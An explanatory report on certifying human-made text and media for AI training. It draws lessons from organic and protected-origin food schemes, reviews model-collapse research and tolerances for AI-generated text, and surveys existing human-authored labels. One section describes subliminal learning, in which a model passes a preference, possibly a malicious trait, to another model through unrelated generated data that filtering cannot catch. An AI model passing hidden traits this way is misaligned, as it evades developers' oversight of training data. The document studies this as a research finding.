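# Certifying human-made text and media for AI training: what organic and protected-origin schemes can teach

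## What it means to certify that data came from people

Companies that build AI models train them on very large collections of text, images, sound and video. Until about 2022, people had made nearly all of it. Generative AI then became widely available, and a growing share of what appears online now comes from models. This matters to developers because a model trained repeatedly on model output tends to lose quality and diversity, which researchers call model collapse. One remedy would be a certificate of human origin, for which someone independent of the seller would check how the material was produced and vouch that people made it.

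Human-origin data means text or media whose expression came from a person and not from a model. A certifier would have to decide in advance how to classify the many mixed cases, such as an essay that a person wrote and a chatbot polished. Labels for human-made books and art already exist, but food certifiers have worked for far longer on a similar problem, since nobody can see whether grain is organic or whether a cheese came from Parma.

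### A quality that buyers cannot check

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson sorted goods by how buyers learn about their quality. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's *The Economics of Credence Goods* illustrates the classes with examples. Petrol is an ordinary good, with well-known characteristics. Clothes are search goods, which a shopper inspects before paying, and wine is an experience good, which the buyer judges by drinking it. Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) added credence goods, whose key quality the buyer cannot check even after using them.

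Their typical example was a repair, where the mechanic knows whether the car needed a new part but the owner knows only that it runs again. In a later paper, *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, Chiu and Karni (2020) attribute the fraud to the seller's greater expertise and to the fact that it costs less for one firm to both diagnose and repair. In their model of two competing repair shops, no equilibrium is free of fraud. They warn against reading it as a general model of credence goods, and grain differs from car repair because the buyer knows what it needs. A feed mill that orders organic corn just cannot tell whether that is what it received.

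Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, surveyed economists' models of such markets and found that every one assumes some protection for the customer. The customer can prove either what the seller did or that the result was bad, in which case the law holds the seller liable. The feed mill has neither protection. Hens lay on ordinary corn too, so there is no bad result to prove, and the farming happened months ago in a field the mill's buyer never saw. Certification addresses this by sending an inspector to the field.

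When it tightened its organic rules, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2023) used the economists' term "credence goods" for organic products, because neither shoppers nor the businesses that buy for resale can easily verify that they are organic. It also sketched the route a bushel of organic feed corn might take. A truck takes the corn from the farm to a grain elevator, where it is mixed with corn from neighbouring farms. A trader buys it, stores it in someone else's warehouse and sells it through a broker who keeps buyer and seller anonymous to each other. It then goes by rail and barge to a grain supplier, who mixes it with imported corn, and on to a feed processor and an egg farm. Under the rules then in force, the trader, the broker, the warehouse and the carriers could all work without a certificate.

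A paragraph of text can have a similar history. Someone writes it on a forum, another site quotes it, a crawler collects both versions, and a data supplier merges them with a few billion other paragraphs. The final reader has less evidence of how the text was produced than the feed mill has for its corn, which may at least carry traces of a forbidden pesticide. The paragraph has only its words and perhaps a date stamp, and Burden, Chiodo and colleagues point out in *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data* that date stamps are easy to change.

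McGurk and Khachaturov (2026), in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, read Darby and Karni's work as implying that formal verification emerges when the gap between claimed and checkable quality is large, the market is big enough to cover the fixed costs, and buyers can coordinate. They believe that markets for human work, including labour and creative work generally, now meet all three conditions. For training data, coordination looks the least certain. There are only a few big AI developers, so they ought to be able to agree more easily than millions of shoppers, but they are also rivals, and each might prefer that another pay to set up the scheme.

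### Four roles in the organic system

Congress passed the Organic Foods Production Act in 1990 and put USDA in charge of national standards, which took effect in October 2002. The standards define what farmers and processors may do and still call their goods organic. USDA is also the accreditor, which means it approves certifiers and checks their work, through its National Organic Program. Under the federal rules that CustomsMobile reproduces, an accreditation lasts five years, and both private bodies and governments can hold one.

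The certifiers, which can be companies, non-profits or state governments, deal with the farms. In July 2023 there were 75 of them, overseeing more than 45,000 farms and businesses, according to *Strengthening Organic Enforcement* (USDA OIG, 2023), a report from the department's inspector general. For 2025, USDA lists "70+" certifiers and 49,143 certified operations, 28,887 in the United States and 20,256 abroad. A certifier must inspect every operation at least once a calendar year. Under the 2023 rule, it must also check during that inspection whether the quantities add up, and make unannounced visits to at least 5% of its operations. This can require a lot of travel. CCOF (2026), a non-profit certifier, has clients in 48 states and three countries.

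A certified operation is the farm, processor or trader that holds the certificate. It files a plan describing how it works, keeps records that an inspector can follow, and now also maintains a fraud prevention plan. The certificate applies to the operation and the crop itself is not marked, so a dishonest holder can use the certificate to sell grain that doesn't qualify. In 2022 federal prosecutors charged a certified Minnesota farmer with showing buyers the certificate while selling grain grown with synthetic fertiliser, along with conventional grain bought from others.

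USDA accredits organic certifiers and audits their work. In January 2026 USDA (2026) reported on its audit of Organic Certifiers, a company in Fairfield, Iowa, with 35 people handling certification for 1,153 operations. The auditors interviewed staff, checked records and observed inspectors on four visits in California and Mexico. In fiscal 2025 USDA carried out 43 audits of certifiers, sent 52 notices of noncompliance and proposed to suspend three accreditations. An outside body, the ANSI National Accreditation Board, reviews USDA in turn and reported no findings for 2025. This means the programme followed its own rules and the usual standards for accreditors, but it is little evidence of how many organic labels are true. In *National Organic Program (NOP) Update for the National Organic Standards Board (NOSB)*, the programme's head, Tucker (2026), listed several weaknesses: certifiers who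 take on too much, gaps in subcontractors' competence, and poor or incomplete data in the public database of certified operations.

USDA's *Organic Insider* (2026) describes a case that involves all the roles. California's state organic programme complained to USDA in 2025 that a certified trader in Mexico had supplied a US berry brand with organic raspberries that tested positive for a prohibited substance. USDA investigated and found that the contamination had happened at a certified grower, also in Mexico, who used the same spraying equipment on nonorganic onion fields without cleaning it well enough. The grower's certifier took action, and the grower settled by giving up certification of the contaminated fields and accepting an extra inspection every year.

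### Protected names

Europe has a second model, the protected designation of origin (PDO), which is a name the EU reserves for food products made in a given area by a given method. PDOs are one type of geographical indication, which the European Commission treats as an intellectual property right in the name of a product whose qualities or reputation come from its place of origin. By June 2026 the EU had registered more than 3,700 geographical indications of all types, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-backed labels drive €75b in sales but face online challenges*. Agence Europe's *European Commission registers 13 new geographical indications for food products* (2026) lists a pear from Bierzo in Spain and a French goat's cheese, Mothais sur feuille, among the newest PDOs.

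To set up a protected designation of origin (PDO), a group of producers writes a product specification that fixes the name, describes the product and the method, and sets the boundary of the area. Every step of production must take place inside that boundary. According to the University of Reading, the European Commission registers the name and member states enforce it. Product certification bodies carry out the inspections and, by EU Monitor's definition, certify that goods comply with the specification. A cheesemaker inside the area who fails the check can still sell the cheese under another name.

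The organic programme has one standard for everybody, whereas each PDO has its own. A data scheme could follow either pattern. A single definition of "human-made" would let buyers compare suppliers easily, but it would have to suit novels, forum posts and medical notes. Separate specifications could fit each kind of material, but buyers would have to read them. The PDO system also shows how a strict rule can include written exceptions. The application form in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/26* (2025) has a heading for derogations on where animal feed comes from, so a producer group can declare that its cows eat some fodder from outside the area. A scheme for human-made text may need a similar exception for spell-checkers.

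### What a certificate would cover

Developers train a language model in stages, using different data at each. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a collection of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Burden and colleagues note that developers have mostly filled these collections by scraping the internet. A person who wrote 1,000 words every day for forty years would produce about 15 million words. A trillion tokens is roughly 750 billion words of English, so it would take some 50,000 such people to write that much, about the number of certified organic operations in the US system. The developer doesn't know most of the real authors. Many are anonymous, and most wrote without any thought of keeping evidence.

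After pretraining, developers use much smaller sets of data that people write or rate to order, called post-training data. Workers write good answers to sample questions, or they compare two of the model's answers and pick the better one. Burden and colleagues say that companies mostly pay for this labour, though a company with millions of users can also ask them for a thumbs up or down and collect more judgements than any paid workforce could supply. When people are paid, the developer or its contractor hires them and can set terms for how they work, so its position looks much more like that of a farm applying for a certificate. But workers paid by the item also have an incentive to pass the questions to a chatbot.

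In rating data, a person compares two answers that usually came from a model, so most of the text is AI-generated by design and the human contribution is the choice between them. A certifier could attest that a person made the choice, but it would be wrong to call the whole dataset human-origin.

Buyers could also read more into "human-origin" than it means. The term is a claim about who produced the expression, not about whether the buyer has permission to use it or whether it is accurate or safe to train on. A human-written novel can be pirated, and a publisher can lawfully license a catalogue that a model wrote. Much human writing online is wrong or abusive, and some model output, such as a correct multiplication table, is accurate. The word "contaminated" is also misleading. Burden and colleagues use it for data mixed with AI output, but they note that developers usually use it for test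 questions that have leaked into the training set.

Food can lose its organic label without being found unfit to eat. In 2025, USDA and customs officers diverted 12,000 metric tons of imports from organic trade into the conventional market. According to Tucker, the goods went on sale as ordinary food, without the organic label or the extra price it brings. Text that fails a human-origin check could likewise still be licensed, correct and useful.

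### Corn gets eaten

The comparison with food is weakest when it comes to copying. A farmer can sell a bushel of grain only once, and it is eventually eaten, whereas a writer can sell the same essay to ten developers and still have it. McGurk and Khachaturov draw on the economics of information for the point that copying such goods costs almost nothing, and they add that generative models have made text that seems new almost as cheap to produce.

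A fraudulent seller can keep a larger share of the price with text than with grain. In the shipments of falsely labelled corn and soybeans that investigators uncovered in 2017, someone still had to grow and ship the grain, so the seller gained only the premium, the extra price that buyers pay for certified goods. A text fraudster has almost no raw material to buy, so nearly the whole price is gain, and even a modest price for human-written text could attract forgeries. A farm's acreage also limits how much it can plausibly sell, while a supplier with a model can fill very large orders quickly.

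Certified data is also easy to alter. A reseller could run a certified collection through a model that rewords each sentence and pass the result on under the old certificate. But software can compute a short fingerprint from a file, called a cryptographic hash, which changes if anyone alters a single character. If the fingerprint is on record, a buyer can confirm that a file is exactly the one the inspector saw, after any number of copies and resales. Grain has no equivalent, because a grain elevator mixes corn from different farms. The fingerprint does not show who wrote the file before the inspector saw it.

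## How much AI-generated text a training supply can tolerate

A fingerprint can show that a file is the one an inspector saw, but the inspector still needs a rule for accepting or rejecting it. Certifiers usually apply such a rule to a lot, a batch of goods or documents that they track and test as one unit. A workable certificate needs a tolerance, the largest share of AI text that a lot may contain and still pass. No supplier of a billion paragraphs could honestly promise that none of them contain AI text, because people paste chatbot answers into forum posts without saying so.

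Buyers would want the tolerance to reflect how much AI text harms the models trained on it. Researchers' estimates of the tolerable share range from one part in a thousand to almost any amount. They differ mostly because researchers make different assumptions about whether developers keep the old human text when they add AI text, and how much the AI text differs from what people would have written.

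### How a model loses rare words

A language model learns the probability of each possible next word from how often words occur in its training text. If a collection of a million words contains some dialect word once, a model that learned the frequencies perfectly would produce that word one time in a million. A second model trained only on a million words written by the first would have about a 37% chance of never seeing the dialect word. In that case, it would give the word a probability of zero, and no later model in a chain trained this way could recover it.

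A word that occurred ten times has only about one chance in 22,000 of vanishing in the first round, but its count drifts from round to round. It might appear seven times in one round and five in the next, and nothing pulls the number back towards ten. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, proved that in idealised models of this kind the number of rounds before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original collection. They also found that when a bell curve is repeatedly refitted to its own samples, its spread shrinks to nothing after about as many rounds as there are samples in each round.

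If the loop runs long enough with no human text, only one outcome is left. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026), each outcome's chance of being the one that survives equals its probability at the start. Real models decline faster than this because they also learn imperfectly, and because developers often run them at a low "temperature", a setting that makes likely words even likelier and so removes rare ones sooner.

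*Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025), a master's thesis from Munich, describes the stages of collapse in real language models. The models lose rare patterns first, while their average performance still looks stable. Later their output becomes less varied and factual errors increase, and in extreme cases the text turns to nonsense. A buyer who looks only at average scores could miss the first stage.

### Replacing the human text or keeping it

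Shumailov and colleagues made the problem widely known with a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They trained each generation of a model on the previous generation's output, and performance fell each time. Experiments of this kind make the strong assumption that new text replaces the old. In practice, web pages from 2015 do not disappear when a chatbot writes new ones, and developers keep their old archives.

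Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size. Error rose round after round when the next model trained only on the new stories, but stayed level or fell when it trained on the new stories and all the earlier ones, including the originals.

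The second group also had more data in each round, which might have explained the difference. So Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran a control that discarded the originals but generated enough new stories to match the growing total. The models still got worse, but more slowly.

They explain why mathematically for a simpler case, fitting a straight-line relationship over and over. If each round's data replaces the last, every round adds the same amount of error and the total grows without limit. If the data accumulates, the error from round *i* counts for only 1/*i*² as much, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65 however many rounds there are. In the control, the terms shrink as 1/*i*, and the total grows slowly but without limit.

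GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the children's stories that served as the "real" data in the story experiment. A fixed collection from outside the loop protected the later models, regardless of who had written it. Human text is the obvious choice for developers because it contains the rare material that models tend to leave out. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) likewise describes keeping some of the human data as a simple remedy.

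Accumulating data does not always prevent decline. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the test on 200,000 pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly with accumulated data, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. In *Collapse or Thrive* (2025), Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues let the data accumulate but trained every generation on a subset of fixed size, as a developer with a fixed computing budget might. Performance declined slowly. A fixed-size sample contains less of the original text as the pool grows. After ten additions, each as large as the original text, that text makes up only one eleventh of the pool. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that accumulating a lot of synthetic data leaves the final model worse than one trained only on real data, even where collapse does not occur.

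Theorists have also linked model collapse to how fast the training data grows. According to *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), training on the same amount of data in every round causes an irreversible loss of information. To prevent this, the amount must grow, and it must grow faster if the model's estimates are biased. Ott proved for simple models that collapse is almost certain unless the data grows fast enough or developers retain it.

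### The one-in-a-thousand result

The most alarming figure comes from *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025), which showed that AI-generated data can cause collapse even when it makes up only one part in a thousand of a training set. An earlier version (2024) gave 1% as its example. A certifier who took either figure at face value would have to set a very strict tolerance.

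However, "collapse" here means that adding more data stops helping, though the model need not get worse. Fitting a straight line shows why. Suppose the true slope is 2, but the AI-generated points follow a slope of 2.1. If a share *p* of the points is AI-generated, then with unlimited data the fitted slope settles at 2 + 0.1*p*. The remaining squared error is *p*² times that of a model trained only on AI data, and more data cannot remove it as long as *p* stays the same.

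When 0.1% of the training data is AI-generated, the leftover error is a millionth of what purely AI-generated data would cause. At 1% it is a ten-thousandth, and at 24% it is about 6%. A tiny share does eventually stop the model from improving, but only when it is already extremely accurate in every other respect. The result also assumes that the AI data stays wrong by a fixed amount while the dataset grows without limit. Better generators would reduce the leftover error. The result is for a fitted line, and language models are much more complicated.

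*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) is a more direct test because it covers large-scale training of language models. It found that one round of training on synthetic data did not necessarily harm performance, which is evidence against applying the theory directly. This result does not show what happens after many rounds.

### How much human text is enough

Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, looked for the smallest ratio of human to synthetic data that guarantees stability. In their setup, the developer adds a batch of each in every round. The model's own output pulls the next model away from human writing, and the fresh human text pulls it back. Once these effects balance, the model's distance from the human pattern equals the synthetic share multiplied by the gap between its temperature-adjusted output and that pattern. The model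 therefore settles closer to human writing when the share of human text is larger.

They then proved how much human data guarantees that training settles near this point. The amount depends on how rare the rarest outcome the model has to learn is. For a model with two equally likely outcomes, as in a coin toss, with temperature 1 and no training error, their formula requires just over eight human examples for each synthetic one. With a hundred equally likely outcomes, it requires about 20,000. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, many of them rare, so the formula would require billions of human examples for each synthetic one.

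That can't be a practical standard, and Marchi and colleagues do not offer it as one. Their condition is sufficient, so training could also be stable with far less human data. They improved on an earlier proof, which measured distance in a way that made almost all patterns look close together when there are many possible outcomes. With this corrected, the proof requires more human text than the earlier version implied. They use "human" loosely, as in the story experiment, to cover any data from a fixed outside source.

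The most useful experiment for finding actual percentages is in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (Wang, 2026). Wang further trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 2,000 samples of encyclopedia text. Wang then used the resulting model to generate new samples, mixed them with fresh human ones in a fixed proportion, and trained a new copy of GPT-2 on the mixture. This process ran for seven rounds. Wang measured perplexity on human text, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better.

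| AI share of each round's data | Perplexity after seven rounds | Increase over the all-human control |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33.47 | none |
| 25% | 34.40 | 0.93 (3%) |
| 50% | 35.91 | 2.44 (7%) |
| 75% | 38.55 | 5.08 (15%) |
| 100% | 126.92 | 93.45 (279%) |

The harm grows gradually until AI-generated text makes up 75% of the training data, then jumps. At a 25% share, most of the harm appeared in the first round, which left perplexity 0.80 above the control. Six more rounds added only 0.13. With Shakespeare in place of encyclopedia text, the increase in perplexity after seven rounds was about 4 at a 50% share and 187 at 100%.

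Wang also tested whether AI text from several models does less damage than text from one. When the mixture contained no human text, perplexity rose by nearly 88 points, and using five models instead of one reduced the final perplexity by only about 2 points. When half the mixture was human text, there was no detectable difference. On this evidence, a certifier probably does not need a separate limit for each generator.

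The experiment may understate the damage. Every round began with a fresh copy of GPT-2, which had already learned from a large amount of web text, so even the 100% condition indirectly included some human data. Perplexity is also an average, which can hide the first stage of collapse. And GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, far fewer than current models. But the experiment may also overstate the damage, because text from such a weak model is probably worse than what a 2026 chatbot writes.

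Wang's paper also includes a mathematical model in which datasets and AI models infect each other like two populations in an epidemic. Contamination persists if each case leads to more than one new case, and Wang's three scenarios gave 1.1, 2.6 and 6.6 new cases per case. Wang describes these as illustrations, since nobody has measured the rates. The speed at which people detect and remove AI text affected the outcome more than any other quantity in the model.

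### How much of the web is AI text

Developers who use no certificate get whatever mixture of human and AI text the web contains. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured that mixture using Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers commonly filter and use for pretraining. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 scans between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that about 24% of pages in the latest scan contained text that a model had written or edited.

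The share was close to zero until 2022. It then grew by 4.6 percentage points a year up to January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. At the current pace it would reach nearly a third by August 2027.

The share varies widely around the average. Visokay and colleagues divided websites into six tiers by how many well-connected sites link to them. The share was 11.6% in the top tier, a few hundred sites such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% in the lowest, which holds small businesses, local groups and personal pages. It was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. It varied even more by type of web address, from 29.5% for .com to 14.6% for .org, 6.1% for .edu and 5.8% for .gov.

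These figures depend on AI detectors, which wrongly flag some human text and miss some AI text, so Visokay and colleagues measured these mistakes and corrected for them. They measured the false positive rate, the share of human-made items that a test wrongly flags, on pages that Common Crawl had saved before 2022. Very little AI text existed then, so they counted every flag as an error. Their main detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones, although they had set its threshold to give a 1% rate on standard test text.

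The detection rate is the share of AI-generated items that a test correctly flags. Estimated from collections whose origin was known, it was about 72% on one large English collection but only 36% on non-English text.

The two rates can be used to estimate the true share of AI-generated text. Suppose a detector flags 27% of a set of English pages, with a false positive rate of 4.5% and a detection rate of 72%. Subtracting the false positive rate from the flagged share leaves 22.5 points, and dividing that by the 67.5-point difference between the two rates gives a true share of one third. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this calculation, with error rates that varied by language, page length, type of address and position in the web. Their final range of 22.9% to 24.4% includes the uncertainty in those rates.

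They also checked the assumption about old pages. A stronger commercial detector flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022, so the main detector's flags there were almost certainly errors. The correction for missed text is weaker. They ran a second detector on the English pages and assumed that the two detectors miss different texts, but in tests both tended to miss some of the same ones, which pushes the estimate down. For non-English pages, the known examples of AI text came mostly from models of about 2023 and covered only some of the languages.

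The 24% is also a share of pages, not words. It includes pages a model wrote entirely and pages where a model edited a person's writing, and developers discard many pages before training. The figure is therefore not equivalent to the 25% row in Wang's table, but the two are close enough to suggest that the web of 2026 is well short of the proportion at which small models broke down.

A buyer can already get the share of AI-generated text down to about 6% by taking only .edu and .gov pages, without paying a certifier. A certificate with a 5% tolerance would be nearly worthless for those pages, but it would be a large improvement for commercial sites.

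### When generated data does as well

Not everyone would pay for training data with less AI text, because some AI text is good to train on. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* distinguishes human text that a model has reworded from textbook-style passages that a model writes from scratch. Mixing reworded text with ordinary text made the trained model's error fall faster. The textbook-style passages often made results worse, especially with small amounts of data. Reworded text still contains its human authors' knowledge, but a certificate of human origin would have to exclude it because a model produced the wording.

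The case for generated data is strongest where a computer can check the answer. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming problems with AI-written solutions that had passed tests. The share of new problems it solved on the first attempt was within one percentage point of that of a model trained on human-written solutions. With the same training problems, correct solutions gave results about 3 points better than incorrect ones.

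Checking can also fail, because models wrote the tests too. Requiring a solution to pass two tests worked better than requiring one, but requiring three or four lowered performance. The extra tests removed a disproportionate number of hard problems, which were the most useful for training. Gureja and colleagues note that human solutions still cover a broader range.

Cost matters more where people are paid for each item. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, November 2026) compared what the same money buys in rating data for post-training. It put a human example at about $1.30, based on the reported cost of an earlier data collection. Generating a conversation with one model and having another pick the better answer cost one to two cents.

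The researchers trained three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on human data and on synthetic data, with data budgets from $100 to $1,000. On general helpfulness, most of the gain from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars. A thousand dollars bought only 769 human examples, which barely changed the models. Human data did not outperform synthetic data at any budget tested for both.

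Banerjee and colleagues then spent $13,000 on 10,000 human examples. These beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but didn't match it on summarising text for any of them. Since 10,000 human examples did better than up to about 98,000 synthetic ones, a single human judgement of helpfulness can probably be more useful than a synthetic one, but far less than a hundred times as useful. Combining the two didn't help either. On summaries, one model's answers won 72% of comparisons when trained on synthetic data, 59% when trained on human data and at most 56% when trained on a mixture.

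An AI judge scored these comparisons, and it may favour models trained on another AI's preferences. Two of the researchers checked its choices on 50 examples per task, and the judge agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other. The human datasets also varied in quality, with one popular source doing much worse than another even after cleaning.

Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, tested whether knowing a text's source helps in choosing training data. A model wrote 160 passages about financial risk, one of two selection rules kept half of them, and the model trained on those before writing the next batch. One rule used a classifier that predicts which model wrote a passage, and favoured passages it could not confidently match to a source. The other kept the passages that were most predictable to a separate reference model.

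Over three rounds, perplexity on human text rose by about 7.4 points a round under the source rule, 7.5 under the predictability rule and 7.4 under random selection. The two rules picked mostly different passages, so similar choices do not explain the similar results. The experiment was small and could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 points or more. It shows that accurate information about origin need not help in choosing among AI passages, but because every passage was AI-generated, it cannot show whether human text would have been better.

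### Traits that pass through generated data

Origin also matters for AI text that looks perfectly good. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pass on a preference through unrelated data, an effect they call subliminal learning. As Xie and Hu describe the experiment, the researchers made a model prefer owls, through either extra training or instructions, and had it generate data unrelated to owls. They filtered the data for the right format, then trained a copy of the original model on it. That copy came to prefer owls as well.

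The same thing happened with images, computer code and written-out reasoning. A preference for owls is harmless, but Xie and Hu point out that a model with malicious traits could pass those on in the same way. Removing examples that mention the trait would not prevent this, because the examples do not mention it. A record of where the data came from could help by letting a developer exclude a particular model's output without first finding anything wrong in the text.

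The effect did not occur when the model that generated the data and the model that learned from it had different starting points. This makes it less worrying for pretraining on the web, because the text comes from many models and a new model usually starts from scratch. The danger is greater in post-training, where a contractor hired to write sample answers might paste them from the developer's own chatbot, which may share a starting point with the model in training. Xie and Hu also say that nobody knows yet whether such traits last through several rounds.

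### Tolerances for different uses

For code and other work that a computer can check, the evidence gives little reason to limit AI text. A buyer would gain more from a record of the tests each solution passed and some assurance that the tests did not filter out the hard problems.

For bulk pretraining text, tolerating about 5% AI-generated text looks reasonable. Wang did not test shares below 25%, but the results allow a rough extrapolation. If the harm shrinks in proportion to the share, 5% would raise perplexity by about 0.6%. If it shrinks with the square of the share, as in the fitted-line example, the increase would be about 0.1%. Both estimates assume that the developer also has plenty of human text in every round, so a certificate should state how many words of human text a lot contains as well as the largest share that may be AI-generated. A developer who keeps a large human archive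 could probably accept more than 5%.

The archive should have a stricter limit, perhaps 1%, because developers would reuse it for every new model and rely on it to preserve rare material. There is no good evidence that a language model needs a limit as strict as 0.1%. Either limit would be hard to enforce by testing alone, since a detector with a false positive rate of 4.5% would flag about 4.5% of an entirely human-made lot.

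Tolerance should be lowest for writing and ratings that a buyer has commissioned from people, partly because of the risk that AI-generated work passes on a model's traits and partly because suppliers can save money by using a model instead. At Banerjee and colleagues' costs, a supplier who lets a model do 5% of an order for 10,000 human ratings saves about $645 on a $13,000 job. An allowance of that size would mostly reward cheating, so the limit should be close to zero, with room only for honest mistakes.

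## What counts as human-made, and the labels that already exist

A 5% tolerance means little until the certifier decides what counts towards it. Mixed cases are hard to classify, such as a person's essay that a chatbot polished, and the organisations that already issue human-made labels would not all treat them the same way. Food certifiers avoid much of this problem because their rules cover what producers do.

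### How food rules become checkable

The US organic standards are mostly rules about what farmers may and may not do. Farmers can use natural substances but not synthetic ones, except where USDA's National List permits a synthetic substance or bans a natural one, such as arsenic. They may not plant genetically engineered seed. A field must have gone three years without a banned substance before its harvest can count as organic.

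Each farm must file a plan that names every substance the farmer intends to use and explains how the farm keeps organic crops apart from non-organic ones. An inspector can then compare the plan with the storeroom, the receipts and the fields. In processed food sold as "organic", at least 95% of the ingredients by weight, excluding water and salt, must be organic. The minimum for food sold as "made with organic" ingredients is 70%. Producers must choose the other 5% of an organic product from approved substances and a short list of farm ingredients that they could not buy in organic form.

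A PDO specification works the same way for a single product. Roquefort must come from the milk of Lacaune sheep on farms in a defined part of southern France, where the animals eat mostly local feed. Cheesemakers use the milk raw and mature the cheese in caves at Roquefort-sur-Soulzon. An inspector can check the breed in flock records and the feed in invoices.

Organic and protected-origin schemes certify how a product is made. Two bushels of corn can be chemically identical and only one of them organic, because the other farmer used synthetic fertiliser. "Human-made" is also a claim about process, since a person and a model could write the same sentence. But organic rules are enforceable because they require practices that an inspector can check, whereas most human-made labels require only that a person wrote the text.

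### Labels that rely on a promise

The best-known label is Human Authored, run by the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation. The Guild launched it for members in January 2025 and opened it in March 2026 to all authors whose books are published in the United States. A book qualifies if people wrote all its text except a "de minimis" (trivial) amount, such as a spell-checker's corrections. This rule follows the US Copyright Office, which requires applicants to exclude AI-generated text beyond that amount from their copyright claims.

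Authors Guild members can certify their books for free. Non-members pay $10 a title and must prove their identity to a verification company. Authors need special permission to register more than ten titles a year. For each title, the author signs a licence agreement promising that the book qualifies. The Guild then issues a numbered mark and lists the book in a public database, but it does not examine the manuscript. According to Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books*, over 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles by the time the scheme expanded.

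An author who lies breaks the licence, infringes the Guild's trademark and may be committing consumer fraud. *Dear Author, Are You Human?*, a post on the scam-warning blog Writer Beware, quotes a further clause that requires the author, if the Guild asks, to notify every distributor and customer who may have received the book.

The Guild has since narrowed the AI use it allows. When it opened the scheme to all authors, it accepted AI for research, brainstorming and outlining. The Authors Guild's current *Human Authored FAQ* allows AI outlining and brainstorming "only at a very high level". Using a model to develop characters and plot falls outside the spirit of the mark, even if the book contains no AI text. Certified books also cannot have AI-generated cover art, although the certificate applies only to the text.

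In November 2026 the Writers' Union of Canada opened a version of the same label to its members. Its *Human Authored Program* page defines a qualifying book as one whose text the author created alone, through "skill, labour, and judgment", without prompting a model to produce it. Members may use AI for spelling, grammar, research, brainstorming, outlining and anything else that does not generate text, so the union is now more permissive about planning than the Guild. As proof, the author makes a legal declaration for each title. The union accepts only books published since 2020, because it considers earlier machine-written books extremely rare.

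Publishers can make the promise instead of authors. *18 Kinderbuchverlage führen gemeinsames Anti-KI-Label ein* (Hesse, 2026) reports that 18 German-language children's publishers introduced a shared label in October 2026 with the words "written, designed, checked" by people. Human authors must write the text and artists must make the illustrations. A person need only select the other design elements, which seems to leave room for an AI-generated border or background. The publishers may use AI for research, analysis and internal work. Hesse says they apparently plan no independent checks.

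### Labels that involve some checking

Books by People's *Defending Organic Literature in an AI World* describes a certification scheme based on documents. A publisher joins as a member, answers questions about its AI policies and registers each title. Reviewers then consider accounts of how the author created the book, the history of the manuscript and what the organisation calls signature analysis. Certified books carry a mark and a QR code that readers can look up. The UK's Intellectual Property Office has approved the scheme's regulations, a legal step for certification marks that does not measure how often the reviewers are right.

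Proudly Human, an Australian scheme, combines a promise with testing. It started with books and long articles and now also covers visual art, music and podcasts. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, reports that applicants verify an email address and phone number, pay, and declare that they made no more than minimal use of generative AI. For text, Proudly Human combines the results of several AI detectors and refuses a certificate if the estimated probability of AI use is too high. A person reviews unclear cases, and applicants can appeal. Staff also check that the published version matches the tested one. BriefGlance's *Human-Certified* reports that applicants sign a legally binding statement and that checks continue after certification for e-books, which authors can alter at any time.

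MadeByHumans is a newsroom tool that Press Gazette, a British trade publication for journalists, built with the software company Flip-Pay and launched in September 2026. AOP's *Press Gazette launches newsroom tool enabling editors to check for AI-generated content* (2026) explains that the system uses commercial detectors to score each item as AI Generated, AI Assisted or Human Made before publication. Publications pay according to use. In November, Press Gazette began to use it for a public badge. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Press Gazette says it may be first verified 'human-made' news outlet*, reports that an editor must review a flagged article but can then override the warning and publish. The system records the checks, and readers can click the badge to see a certificate.

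Press Gazette says it may be the first news outlet to be "independently verified" as human-made. But it owns half of the venture that does the verifying, and Abu-Fadel notes that its announcement mentions no outside audit or error rates. The threat of losing the badge is also weak, because the venture would have to withdraw it from its own co-owner.

Verify My Writing relies almost entirely on a test. The author pays up to $90 for a scan by a detector called Pangram and another $10 for certificates, and a "human score" of 95 or above earns a seal. Schemes like this infer how a text was written from a property of the finished text. That is like calling corn organic if it tests clean for pesticide, even though the test would miss synthetic fertiliser.

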